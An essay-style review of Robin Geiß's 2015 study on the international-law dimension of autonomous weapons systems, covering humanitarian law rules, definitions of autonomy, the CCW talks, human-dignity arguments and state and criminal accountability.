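# Robin Geiß's 2015 study on autonomous weapons and international law

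## The legal debate before October 2015

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. United Nations documents call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and their opponents call them killer robots. In October 2015 the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), a German political foundation close to the Social Democratic Party, published *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems* by Robin Geiß (printed as Geiss), a German professor of international law at the University of Glasgow. Geiss (2015) urged Germany to seek a binding international ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons.

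Geiß acknowledged that no such weapon existed yet, so the lawyers were arguing about machines that nobody could test. Two months later, in *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems*, a working paper with funding from the German Foreign Office, Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues (2015) agreed that none existed and found a good deal of conjecture on all sides.

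### Geiß, the foundation and the German government

Geiß came to autonomous weapons through the law of war. He had been a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, and its delegate to the UN Human Rights Council. He then held a chair at Potsdam and moved to Glasgow in 2013. According to the University of Glasgow's profile *Professor Robin Geiss*, he also belonged from 2011 to 2013 to the expert group behind the Tallinn Manual. The manual sets out how existing international law applies to cyberwar, which, like autonomous weapons, involved new technology and few precedents.

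The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) is one of Germany's party foundations, which are largely publicly funded and advise politicians on policy. Its working group on international security had members from the Bundestag (the federal parliament), federal ministries and research institutes. In *Les nouvelles technologies militaires numériques et les systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2015), the group called it wholly unacceptable to leave the decision to kill people entirely to machines. It also complained that the German debate was still struggling to get organised, while specialists in the United States had been discussing the subject for a long time.

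The Social Democrats were then the junior partner in Angela Merkel's government, and the coalition agreement promised to work for the outlawing of autonomous weapons, as the political scientist Frank Sauer noted in a 2014 issue of the series Global Governance Spotlight. That promise was a more immediate reason to want a lawyer's opinion, because somebody had to say which weapons a treaty would cover and why existing law was not enough. The question was especially awkward for Germany because its army operated Patriot and MANTIS, air-defence systems that can shoot down incoming missiles or shells without human intervention when there is no time for any. The University of Glasgow confirms in *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a later account of Geiß's influence, that he addressed the study's recommendations to the German government.

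### The rules already in force

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Its general rules cover all weapons, including autonomous weapons, which it does not mention. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. In *Autonome Waffensysteme und Völkerrecht*, Rauch (2020) surveys the legal literature on each of these rules.

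The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and on military objectives. A man crossing a field with a rifle may be a fighter or a shepherd guarding his flock, and only the fighter is a lawful target. A fighter who drops his rifle and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target either. Uniforms and visible weapons often do not show whether someone may be attacked, so a soldier has to interpret what people are doing.

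Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Destroying a large ammunition depot may justify some risk to the people in the house next door, but destroying one parked army truck does not justify bringing down a full apartment block. In 2003, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal judged such cases by what a reasonably well-informed person could have expected in the circumstances at the time. There is no fixed formula for weighing military advantage against civilian lives, and critics of AWS emphasize this because software would seem to need one.

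The duty to take precautions runs from the planning of an attack to its end. The British campaign group Article 36 writes in *Targeting people* (2019) that parties must take "constant care" to spare civilians, and that attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not legally protected. If a school bus drives onto a bridge that a crew is about to bomb, the crew has to wait or call off the attack. With an autonomous weapon system, the dispute is over whether a soldier must watch the system throughout and be able to stop it.

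Those three rules govern the conduct of attacks. Article 36 of the Protocol, from which the campaign group takes its name, applies earlier and requires a state to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. An army that wants to post a robotic gun on a contested border, for example, would first have to find out whether the gun would keep firing at a soldier who surrenders. The treaty prescribes no procedure for this check, and each state does its own. Lawyers also disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on states outside the Protocol, such as the United States.

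The last relevant rule is the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and is now part of customary law. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience still apply where no treaty covers a case. An army that sent a machine to hunt down individual fighters could not defend itself merely by pointing out that no treaty mentions such machines. It is less clear how much the clause forbids by itself, and states and experts disputed its relevance. Opponents of AWS supported their use of the clause with a 2013 survey of Americans, though one survey in one country is weak evidence of the public conscience worldwide. In that survey, 55 per cent opposed these weapons, and according to Sauer and to Dickow and colleagues, 40 per cent of all respondents were strongly opposed.

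Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, and Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer, would not rule out that a machine could follow these rules. A machine feels no fear, stress or anger, which lie behind many violations by soldiers. It also has no instinct to save itself, so it could wait longer to identify people before firing. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a software check that would assess each attack against the rules of IHL before the weapon fired. Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics, replied that sensors might never distinguish civilians reliably, and that programmers have no objective measure of disproportionate suffering. In 2020, Rauch considered both questions still open and thought proportionality the harder of the two, which seems right.

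One way round the difficulty is to use AWS only where there are no civilians. Rauch rejected this because such places are rare and a combatant may surrender anywhere. The objection is weaker under water or in the air, where Dickow and colleagues observed the strongest trend towards autonomy.

### Remote-controlled, automated, autonomous

Much of the early confusion came from drones. A person far away steers a remote-controlled weapon, chooses its target and fires it. The armed drones used in Afghanistan are of this type, however sophisticated their electronics. An automated weapon carries out pre-programmed steps predictably in a narrow setting. The usual example is the Phalanx gun on warships, which detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles. An autonomous weapon would find and attack targets by itself in an open, changing environment. The boundary between automated and autonomous weapons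 is blurred, and Wegmann (2014), in *Autonomie unbemannter Waffensysteme*, found that participants in the debate did not always observe it.

In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaign organisation based in New York, offered a simpler scheme that classifies weapons by the person's role in the "loop", the sequence of selecting a target and attacking it.

- With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person decides that it should.
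- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can do everything alone, but a person supervises and can step in.
- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene directly once the weapon is running.

In the second category, a supervisor may have a stop button but still lack any real control, because the system works too fast or delivers more information than anyone can absorb. Rauch therefore treats the second and third categories together. The ICRC did not use degrees of autonomy and asked only whether people were handing critical decisions, those over life and death, to a system.

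Two weapons of the time show how small the differences between categories of autonomy could be. Harpy, an Israeli drone, flies to a designated area and searches for enemy radar stations. It can also attack them on its own if its operators enabled the attack mode before launch. The SGR-A1 is a stationary armed robot that South Korea placed near its border with North Korea. Its sensors detect people, and it can shoot at them once a soldier gives permission. It also had a mode that required no permission, though reportedly nobody had activated it. Under the Human Rights Watch scheme, a change of mode could therefore move the same gun from "in the loop" to a higher category.

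What a ban would cover depends on how it defines autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense used the definition that opens this section, and a radar-hunting drone like Harpy arguably meets it. The British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems with a human level of situational understanding. Sharkey objected that no such system existed or was likely to soon, so a treaty using the British definition would have prohibited almost nothing.

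Dickow and colleagues tried to avoid a strict division between autonomous and other weapons by scoring systems on fifteen characteristics, including armament, human involvement and information processing. They tentatively suggested that a system with at least half the maximum score deserved closer examination. Harpy scored below that threshold. The only systems above it were an extrapolated version of a planned American combat drone and an imaginary robot insect, alone or in a swarm. Because the score combines autonomy with firepower, it is more a measure of overall risk than a test of which weapons are autonomous. Many of the values were also estimates.

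### The road to Geneva

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before they existed. Human Rights Watch expected full autonomy within 20 to 30 years. Stephen Goose, who directed the organisation's arms work, argued in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014) that delegating life-or-death decisions to machines attacks human dignity. This moral argument does not depend on how well the machines perform, whereas the argument that they cannot distinguish civilians from combatants weakens as sensors improve.

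In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, submitted a report to the Human Rights Council. He recommended that states declare moratoria on lethal autonomous robots, rather than a ban, until they had agreed on an international framework. In the same month a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had 51 member groups in 24 countries a year later.

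The matter then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states prohibit or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty had five separate protocols at the time, and campaigners were encouraged by the fourth, which had banned blinding lasers pre-emptively. Sauer, a member of a scientists' network critical of military robots, warned in Global Governance Spotlight that this precedent was weaker than it looked, because autonomous weapons matter far more to armies than blinding lasers did and civilian laboratories develop much of the same technology. The CCW also decides by consensus and had a poor record. It had failed to ban anti-personnel mines, so supporters of a ban negotiated their own treaty elsewhere in 1997. Sauer thought that states that wanted autonomous weapons might be using the CCW to stall the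 opposition.

In November 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the meeting, which 87 states attended in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Legal questions took up the most time and produced the sharpest disagreement. The invited legal experts largely agreed that international humanitarian law need not rule out autonomous weapons, and lawyers, roboticists and campaigners in the room objected heatedly. Governments also disagreed. Austria and Mexico held that using such weapons was incompatible with international law, Wegmann reports, while the Czech Republic replied that they were not illegal as such and that armies could use them lawfully. France and the United States thought it too early even to define them, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

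The limited common ground was the phrase "meaningful human control". *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, by the group Article 36, had proposed that the talks concentrate on such control over individual attacks. Germany, France, Britain and others said they wanted to preserve it, but nobody had settled what "meaningful" required. Sauer called the concept an empty signifier, and its vagueness probably helps to explain why so many governments could endorse it. The American directive of 2012 required only an "appropriate" level of human judgment, and campaigners pointed out that in some situations the appropriate level might be none.

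The German ambassador Michael Biontino chaired a second meeting from 13 to 17 April 2015. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, its mandate was to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this field. It could not negotiate. The United States said that any use of these weapons would have to comply with applicable law. In the U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), it added that this meant human rights law and national law for policing, border control and crowd control.

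By then, states' positions ranged from waiting, through a moratorium or tight regulation, to a complete ban. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See had called for a ban in 2014. Israel and the United States wanted more research and development before deciding. France and Britain said that they would not develop autonomous weapons, but would not support a ban for the time being. Dickow and colleagues found that no member state admitted to seeking such weapons. Germany told the meeting that it would not accept a decision over life and death "taken solely by an autonomous system", and called this a red line. This was firmer than the French and British position, but it was not legally binding.

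Pressure from outside the CCW was growing. At a conference in Buenos Aires in summer 2015, well-known artificial intelligence researchers warned in an open letter that autonomous weapons were years rather than decades away, and described them as a third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear arms. The CCW's members were to decide on 13 November whether and how to continue the talks (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015). The FES published Geiß's study a few weeks before that date.

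## What the study argued in 2015

Geiß wrote that no completely autonomous weapon existed, but that armies were giving their systems more and more autonomy, so states should regulate the development internationally. He argued that they should start from the assumption that nobody may delegate "critical decisions" to a completely autonomous system, for legal and ethical reasons. In particular, a human being must always keep control over life and death and make the final decision. He said the German government should therefore press for the highest possible degree of human control over critical decisions and for a binding ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons. It should do this at the United Nations, especially under the CCW, and in other forums if necessary.

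That outline follows the study's published summary. Rauch reports much of the study's reasoning in a survey that cites the German edition throughout. That edition, *Die völkerrechtliche Dimension autonomer Waffensysteme*, also appeared in 2015. Rauch's bibliography lists Bonn as the place of publication but gives no month.

### From critical decisions to a ban

Geiß defines critical decisions as those that affect important legal interests, above all the rights to life and physical integrity. The Red Cross used the term more narrowly, for decisions about life and death. Geiß's rule would therefore require the highest possible human control over a robot that fires rubber bullets into a crowd, because the bullets can injure people. His ban would probably not cover the robot, because he confined the ban to lethal weapons. The rule would not obviously affect Germany's MANTIS guns when they shoot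 down an incoming shell, which has no crew, but it would affect a Patriot battery that fired by itself at a crewed aircraft.

The demand for a "final decision" by a human being is harder to apply. A weapon that needs a soldier's approval for each shot clearly meets it. If the weapon fires unless a soldier presses a stop button within four seconds, the soldier arguably still has the last word, but it would be a stretch to call that a decision. A treaty would have to define both "final decision" and "meaningful human control".

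Whether completely autonomous weapons already existed depended on the definition. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), counted the radar-hunting drone Harpy as an autonomous weapon already in limited use. Rieke Arendt, then a doctoral candidate in law at Potsdam, had classed it as automated in *Autonomous weapon systems and proportionality*, posted on the website Völkerrechtsblog on 27 May 2015. She called a weapon automated if a given input always produced the same output, and autonomous only if it had some latitude to choose among several outputs. Harpy was automated by this definition because it attacks whatever matches a radar station and cannot prefer the second station it meets to the first. Arendt's definition supports Geiß's statement that no autonomous weapon existed, but a ban that used it would not cover Harpy.

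Geiß's advice to look beyond the UN had precedents in the 1997 mine treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Like-minded states negotiated the cluster munitions ban outside the CCW, as Rosert and Sauer recount. Such a treaty does not need the consent of the states that most want the weapon, but it does not bind them without that consent.

### Whether machines could follow the rules

Geiß combined two objections, that machines cannot apply international humanitarian law and that they should not decide to kill people at all. Better technology might answer the first but not the second. Heyns (2017), the former UN special rapporteur, treated them separately. He first asked "can they do it?" and then argued that the right to dignity raised a further question.

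Geiß also expected autonomous weapons to make wars easier and cheaper to fight. Rauch explains that they need fewer ground staff and no remote link, which can fail or lag. The worry is that a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may go to war more readily. But this concern about consequences seems to have been a side point for Geiß, who argues for the ban on legal and ethical grounds in his summary.

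Distinction often depends on interpreting behaviour, and Geiß pointed out that it is hard to program rules for ambiguous and unforeseen situations. The Red Cross's guidance on civilians who join the fighting shows the difficulty. As Amanda Sharkey explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), the guidance treats a civilian as a lawful target only if their actions do enough harm to military operations, cause that harm directly, and are meant to help one side against the other.

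Suppose villagers drag tree trunks across a road an hour before an army convoy arrives. A camera can record the trunks, and software can estimate the delay, but understanding whether the villagers want to trap the convoy or are protesting about their water supply may require knowing about last week's quarrel with the mayor. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, mentions insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry rifles. A person could recognise either scene from ordinary knowledge of how people live.

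Soldiers misread such scenes too, so the fair comparison is between machines' errors and people's. Reliability depends on where a system is used, and *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises opponents of AWS for treating it as a simple measure. A system might identify tanks in a desert almost without error and still fail badly in a market town. This weakens any claim that machines are too unreliable everywhere or that a good test score makes them safe to use.

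#### An invented attack

Geiß argued that proportionality requires a complex value judgment based on all the circumstances of the case. He doubted that autonomous weapons would ever be able to make such a judgment.

Suppose a rocket launcher is parked beside a bakery with six people inside. A large bomb has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and a 50 per cent chance of killing each person in the bakery, so the expected number of civilian deaths is 6 × 0.5 = 3. A small missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and a 15 per cent chance of killing each person, so the expected number is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9.

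A computer can do these sums and recommend the missile as the less deadly option. Noel Sharkey, the robotics professor, called this the "easy" proportionality problem. The "hard" one is deciding whether the launcher justifies any attack when it is next to a full bakery. To calculate that, a programmer would have to state how many civilian lives destroying the launcher is worth. If it is worth two, the missile's expected advantage is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which exceeds 0.9, so the machine fires. If it is worth one, the expected advantage is 0.8, so the machine does not fire.

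The sensor data are the same whether the right value is one or two, so a better camera would not settle the question. The value should also change if the launcher is about to fire on a crowded barracks, or if a ceasefire begins in an hour. Even this calculation is too simple, because the law forbids only excessive harm, and somebody would also have to put a number on "excessive".

#### Arendt's objection

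Arendt wrote her post as a reply to two other lawyers. Sebastian Wuschka had argued on the same site that nobody could ever entrust proportionality assessments to a machine, because it is not human. Rebecca Crootof had answered that nobody needed to, since the commander makes the assessment before sending the weapon out. Arendt rejected Crootof's solution. She argued that Additional Protocol I places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and that if the machine chooses among targets, the final assessment falls to the machine.

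She divided the assessment into two steps. The first, estimating the military advantage and the civilian losses, seemed feasible to her because simulation programs already helped commanders do it. The second, weighing the advantage against the losses, did not seem feasible because nobody had found a way to quantify it. Her view and Geiß's were similar up to this point.

But Arendt denied that states must ban machines that cannot weigh civilian harm. She argued that such machines may lawfully carry out only attacks that are unlikely to cause any. In the invented case, the machine would have to leave the launcher alone while anyone was in the bakery, but it could destroy an identical launcher in an empty quarry. Her objection seems correct if we consider proportionality alone, since that rule supports a tight restriction on use but not a ban.

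A weak point of the restriction is that the machine itself must establish that no civilians are near. If it mistakes a full bakery for an empty one, it never assesses proportionality. The case for allowing these weapons therefore still depends on distinction.

*Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a journal article published in August 2015, examined features of the proportionality rule that count against AWS and others that might help civilians if armies used these weapons. It concluded that machines cannot assess proportionality by themselves at the operational or strategic level, and that people would not disappear from the battlefield in the near future.

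#### Whether the existing law fits

Geiß also considered whether using an autonomous weapon in any area with civilians would automatically breach the duty to take precautions. In Rauch's view, the answer depends on how reliably the weapon follows the other rules, which makes this another technical question.

Another question was whether IHL suits these weapons at all, or whether machines should meet stricter rules than soldiers because they have superior technical abilities and no emotions. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint has perhaps two seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb, and the law makes some allowance for a reasonable mistake. A robot might not deserve the same allowance, because it has no instinct to save itself. Rauch replied that lawyers can apply a stricter standard within IHL, and that one body of law should continue to cover all weapons. That seems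 safer, because IHL's protections for civilians would not apply to a weapon outside it.

### Whether machines should decide at all

Geiß held that human dignity requires others to see and treat each person as a unique and valuable individual. An algorithm cannot do this because it has no judgment, compassion or mercy. In Rauch's quotation from the German text, the victim becomes the "mere object of a mathematically calculated decision to kill". Geiß concluded that a machine's decision over life and death violates human dignity. On this view, it does not matter whether the victim was a lawful target or how accurate the shot was. Heyns similarly told people who expected precise machines to save lives that human rights were not a "numbers game".

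The right to life is less useful than dignity to supporters of a complete ban. It forbids arbitrary killing, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice held that in war IHL determines what is arbitrary. A machine that obeyed IHL would therefore respect the right to life. Rauch adds the condition that a state or a person can be held responsible for what the machine does. Heyns disagreed because he thought the absence of human deliberation made a killing arbitrary in itself. But if the court's approach is right, an argument from the right to life depends on how well the technology works, and only dignity can support a ban on machines that work perfectly.

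Human rights treaties may not apply to an attack by an autonomous weapon, however dignity is defined. They generally protect people under a state's jurisdiction, and in 2001 the European Court of Human Rights held that bombing a place from the air, without troops on the ground, did not bring its inhabitants under the attacker's jurisdiction. The German lawyer Robert Frau argued that a drone is different if it can linger for hours and follow one person, because the fear of death it causes is an extreme exercise of public power. Tassilo Singer thought the length of its stay irrelevant and asked whether the machine was doing something comparable to what a soldier or policeman with authority over the person would do. A humanoid robot searching a house might meet that test, but an aircraft at high altitude usually would not. Rauch concluded that courts would have to decide case by case. This difficulty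 limits Geiß's legal reasons for his rule on critical decisions, but not his ethical ones.

#### Lin and the guided missile

The American philosopher Patrick Lin raised the ethical problem at the CCW meeting of April 2015, half a year before the English edition of Geiß's study came out. In *The right to life and the Martens Clause*, Lin (2015) observed that critics of AWS took dignity to require accountability, remedy and respect. States could secure accountability, and with it a remedy, by naming a responsible person, though this might be unfair to that person. Respect was harder to secure, but few soldiers think about an enemy's hopes and fears before they shoot, and some act out of racism or hatred.

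Lin also argued that nobody asks a bullet, a guided missile or a dog used in war to respect its target. If a machine has no capacity for respect, it may be a mistake to hold it to a standard designed for beings that have one. The people who design the weapon and send it out could also do the moral reflection beforehand. He saw one difference in the critics' favour, which was that a soldier can at least act for the right reasons, while a robot cannot act for any reasons at all.

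Lin used German law to show that dignity can outweigh security. After the September 2001 attacks, Germany passed a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, and the constitutional court struck it down in 2006. The law would have treated the passengers as objects, as part of the aircraft, and as numbers to weigh against the people on the ground. Geiß's phrase "mere object" closely resembles this reasoning. Lin noted that the parallel is imperfect, because the passengers were innocent and an autonomous weapon may be aimed at an enemy soldier. He thought the dignity argument needed more work before it could support a ban, and that without that work it amounted to a "yuck" factor.

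His questions show that a machine's lack of compassion cannot fully explain why its victim would suffer an indignity, since a guided missile has no compassion either. They do not refute the inference from the machine's lack of feeling to the victim's indignity.

#### Birnbacher and the drone

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher published his criticism, *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), in a book that Geiß co-edited. He described dignity as an open concept, which is why states that agree on little else can all endorse it. According to Amanda Sharkey, he objected to people using the word for the whole of morality or simply to express revulsion. He also held that dignity belongs to individuals and not to the human species. That last objection hardly applies to Geiß, whose argument was about the individual person being targeted.

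Birnbacher tied dignity to a short list of basic rights, including the right not to be severely humiliated, the right to a minimum quality of life, and the right not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. He argued that an autonomous weapon would mainly infringe the rights of civilians, because soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out. This is the weaker part of his case, since conscripts often cannot opt out. People who live under unpredictable machines might suffer such dread that it violated their dignity, much as torture does. But remote-controlled missiles and drones can cause the same dread, even though a person chooses every target.

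Birnbacher's criticism goes further than Lin's. He argues that the suffering violates dignity, and that the machine's part in the decision adds no further violation. If he is right, Geiß's argument either fails or also counts against many weapons that Geiß did not propose to ban.

Later critics have made the point more general. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* challenges supporters of a ban to name a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. Supporters have not agreed on one. It cannot be that nobody sees the victim as an individual, because an artillery crew shelling a map square doesn't see its victims either. A better candidate is that no person has decided to attack this particular target, which is close to Geiß's demand for a final human decision. This would also cover anti-personnel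 mines, though most supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons would be content with that. Artillery remains an awkward case, since the crew chose the square but not the people in it.

#### Rosert and Sauer's defence

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, wanted campaigners to make human dignity their main argument. The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions had succeeded by showing that these weapons could not distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the campaign against autonomous weapons had copied that argument. Rosert and Sauer considered this risky, because the argument would fail if machines learned to make the distinction well enough. It also implies that machines may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe, so states might settle for restrictions, such as allowing autonomous weapons only at sea or in marked zones. Arendt's conclusion in 2015 had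 been a restriction of this type.

They answered the complaint about vagueness by pointing out that IHL relies on "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering", which are vague too. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an unclear concept cannot support a treaty. It is a weaker reply to Birnbacher, whose definition of dignity was fairly clear and still did not support the conclusion they wanted.

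The study gave two answers to the objection that a dead person is equally dead whoever fired. The first is that the victim loses the right to be recognised as a human being in death. The second is that a society in which no soldier bears the burden of having killed may lose touch with its own humanitarian norms. The second answer is stronger because it does not depend on what the victim experiences or knows. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Dignity*, a chapter held in Leiden University's repository, similarly argues that the injury is to the living, who give up their right and responsibility to think about complex decisions of value.

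Part of Rosert and Sauer's case was tactical. They wrote that most people react viscerally to these weapons, and in a 2018 YouGov poll 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to artificial intelligence. An argument's popularity helps a campaign but does not show that the argument is sound, and Lin had warned against doing ethics by survey.

Amanda Sharkey supported a ban but found the limits of machines a more convincing argument for it than dignity. She agreed that autonomous weapons offend against dignity, but thought other weapons do too. In 2018 she saw no good reason to expect that anyone could program or train a machine to understand what is morally acceptable. Rosert and Sauer thought the necessary progress unlikely but possible. They therefore disagree largely about how to plan for a technical forecast that may be wrong. Geiß's demand for a permanent ban depends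 on the dignity argument if the forecast is wrong and machines can identify every target correctly, because the only remaining objection would be that no human made the decision.

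## Accountability and Geiß's 2016 statement to states

Critics fear that in many cases nobody would be held accountable when an autonomous weapon attacks people whom the law protects. They call this the accountability gap. The published summary of Geiß's study does not mention the problem, but Rauch reports what Geiß wrote about it in the German edition.

### Responsibility in the 2015 study

Geiß thought it too simple to blame someone just for performing a human act such as switching the weapon on. A court would have to ask in each case whether that person could foresee the result and whether the law attributes it to them. Manufacturers and programmers often cannot foresee it, because they believe that the system works and know little about its future missions. The officials who carry out the Article 36 review are also hard to blame if every test suggested that the weapon would operate lawfully.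 It is much easier to blame a programmer who builds a weapon to commit war crimes, or a commander who deploys one for that purpose.

Some lawyers hoped to close the gap with command responsibility, which makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Geiß refused to extend this doctrine to machines. Machines behave less predictably than soldiers, so a commander who does not actually see the weapon break the law would hardly have had reason to know. He concluded that complete autonomy would leave gaps in international criminal law, and he proposed filling them with new offences of endangerment. Like drunk driving laws, these would punish people for creating a danger even if no one is hurt.

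States would have to conclude a new treaty or amend the statute of the International Criminal Court to create such offences, and Rauch doubted that they would. She thought it more realistic to read the existing article on command responsibility broadly, as Tassilo Singer had suggested. On Singer's reading, it would be enough that the commander knew the weapon was fully autonomous and knew the setting in which it would operate. But the article also requires "effective control" over the subordinate, and Rauch warned that lawyers cannot simply ignore those words.

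Geiß found state responsibility simpler because, in principle, the state whose forces deploy the weapon is responsible for violations it causes. He added that if a state is responsible only where some person was to blame, the same problems arise as in criminal law. He returned to this difficulty in Geneva six months later.

### What Geiß told states in April 2016

Geiss (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told delegates at the third CCW meeting of experts (11 to 15 April 2016) that the usual models of accountability depend on control or foreseeability. For example, a driver is responsible for a crash because she steers the car and can see where it is going. More autonomy reduces both control and foreseeability, in self-driving cars as much as in weapons.

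Even so, he saw no "inevitable or insurmountable" accountability gap. He thought states could overcome the difficulties by regulating and by clarifying existing law, at least for state responsibility. He conceded that the conceptual problems are greater for individual criminal responsibility. Nothing in principle prevents the law from holding a state or a person responsible for what a robot does, so he saw no need to turn robots into "e-persons" or other legal entities, and he rejected holding the robot itself accountable. The CCW's member states have since affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) records.

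A state is responsible for an internationally wrongful act if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Geiß saw no particular difficulty with attribution as long as humans decide whether to deploy autonomous weapons. A member of the armed forces is an organ of the state, so if she sends a robot on a combat mission, everything the robot does there is attributable to the state.

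The breach is harder to establish. Some rules of international humanitarian law are broken whenever certain facts occur, regardless of anyone's state of mind, while others require fault, meaning intent, recklessness or negligence. Geiß considered it unsettled which rules require fault. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* likewise traces the difficulty to older weaknesses in the law, particularly its unclear treatment of mistakes, rather than to artificial intelligence.

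### One accident, five rules

Geiß illustrated the problem with a thoroughly tested and properly authorised weapon that unexpectedly breaks the law on a complicated battlefield. Nothing suggests that the commander acted with intent or negligence, and it may be impossible to prove what went wrong. Suppose that an army sends an armed robot into a town to destroy armoured vehicles, and the robot destroys a fire engine and kills its crew of two.

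If the law forbids any attack on a civilian vehicle, even a mistaken one, the state is liable for the robot's attack on the fire engine. The attack alone is a breach, and it is attributable to the state because an officer deployed the robot.

If the same rule is read as forbidding only deliberate or careless attacks, the state is not liable, because the commander was neither malicious nor careless and a robot has no state of mind. Attributing the robot's conduct to the state does not change this, since nobody was at fault.

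If an autonomous weapon hit a fire engine and killed its crew, strict liability would require the state to pay compensation without any proof of fault. Geiß argues that a state that benefits from a technology nobody fully understands should also bear its risks. He spoke of "predictable unpredictability", meaning that an army can know the weapon will make mistakes but not which ones.

Presumed liability reverses the burden of proof, so the state is liable unless it shows that nobody was at fault. A state could avoid liability if its army had full test records and a clear log of the commander's decisions, but it would probably have to pay if the army could not explain what happened. This would greatly help a bereaved family that cannot inspect the software, unless the state could prove that the accident was blameless.

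Finally, a lawyer might examine what the state did before the mission. If reasonable armies fit such robots with an automatic switch-off and this state's army did not, the state is liable for breaching its due diligence obligation, even though the commander did nothing wrong. If the state took every precaution a reasonable actor would have taken, it is not liable.

Strict liability is therefore the only remedy Geiß proposed that would reliably cover his example. He wanted to combine liability rules with duties of care, and the example shows why those duties would not be enough alone.

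### Duties before deployment

Geiß nevertheless put prevention first. He found a legal basis for this in common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which obliges states to respect and "ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. From this he derived duties to reduce the risk of unlawful harm before a weapon is used. He considered an Article 36 review only the first step, because even a carefully reviewed weapon may malfunction.

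The duties would grow with the danger. They would be light for a robot in a predetermined area with no people, and very heavy for one in a crowded, fast-changing city. The range of the robot's tasks and its technical features would matter too. The possible precautions Geiß listed were automatic deactivation, real-time monitoring and cautious programming, such as making the robot shoot second or check its target twice.

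Due diligence means doing what a reasonable actor would do, and Geiß acknowledged as a weak point that nobody yet knew what was reasonable with a new technology. There were no benchmarks and little practical experience, and the duties would remain "empty shells" unless states specified them. Without specified duties, a government accused of failing to monitor its robot could reply that no other army monitored its robots either.

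### A precedent from space

Geiß pointed to the law on outer space, including the 1972 Space Liability Convention, as an example of strict liability. Under that treaty, a state that launches an object into space is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so nobody has to prove that the engineers were careless. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981.

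Under the same convention, a state whose satellite damages another state's satellite in orbit is liable only if it was at fault. The distinction makes sense because both owners chose to take the risk, while people on the ground did not. A similar division might suit autonomous weapons, with strict liability towards civilians and ordinary rules between the armies. Geiß did not propose this in Geneva, but it would address part of the problem he raised there.

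Liability without fault is hard to apply to weapons because armies build them to cause damage. A satellite falling on a house is clearly an accident, but a robot that destroys an enemy tank is working as intended, and no state would agree to pay for the tank. Even civilian deaths can be lawful, since the proportionality rule permits some of them. A liability treaty would have to cover either all civilian harm, including harm from lawful attacks, or only unlawful harm. If it covered only unlawful harm, nobody would have to prove fault, but there would still be arguments about whether the attack was lawful. Geiß said that the application of such rules in war needed further thought. His other example, Volvo's promise to accept full liability for accidents caused by its self-driving technology, has the same limitation, because cars, unlike weapons, are not meant to cause damage.

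### Human Rights Watch's case for the gap

*Mind the Gap*, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic published in April 2015, makes the fullest case that the accountability gap is real. It is mainly about individuals, and it accepts that one could assign state responsibility "relatively easily" to the state using the weapon. Its disagreement with Geiß is therefore less about the law than about which kind of accountability matters.

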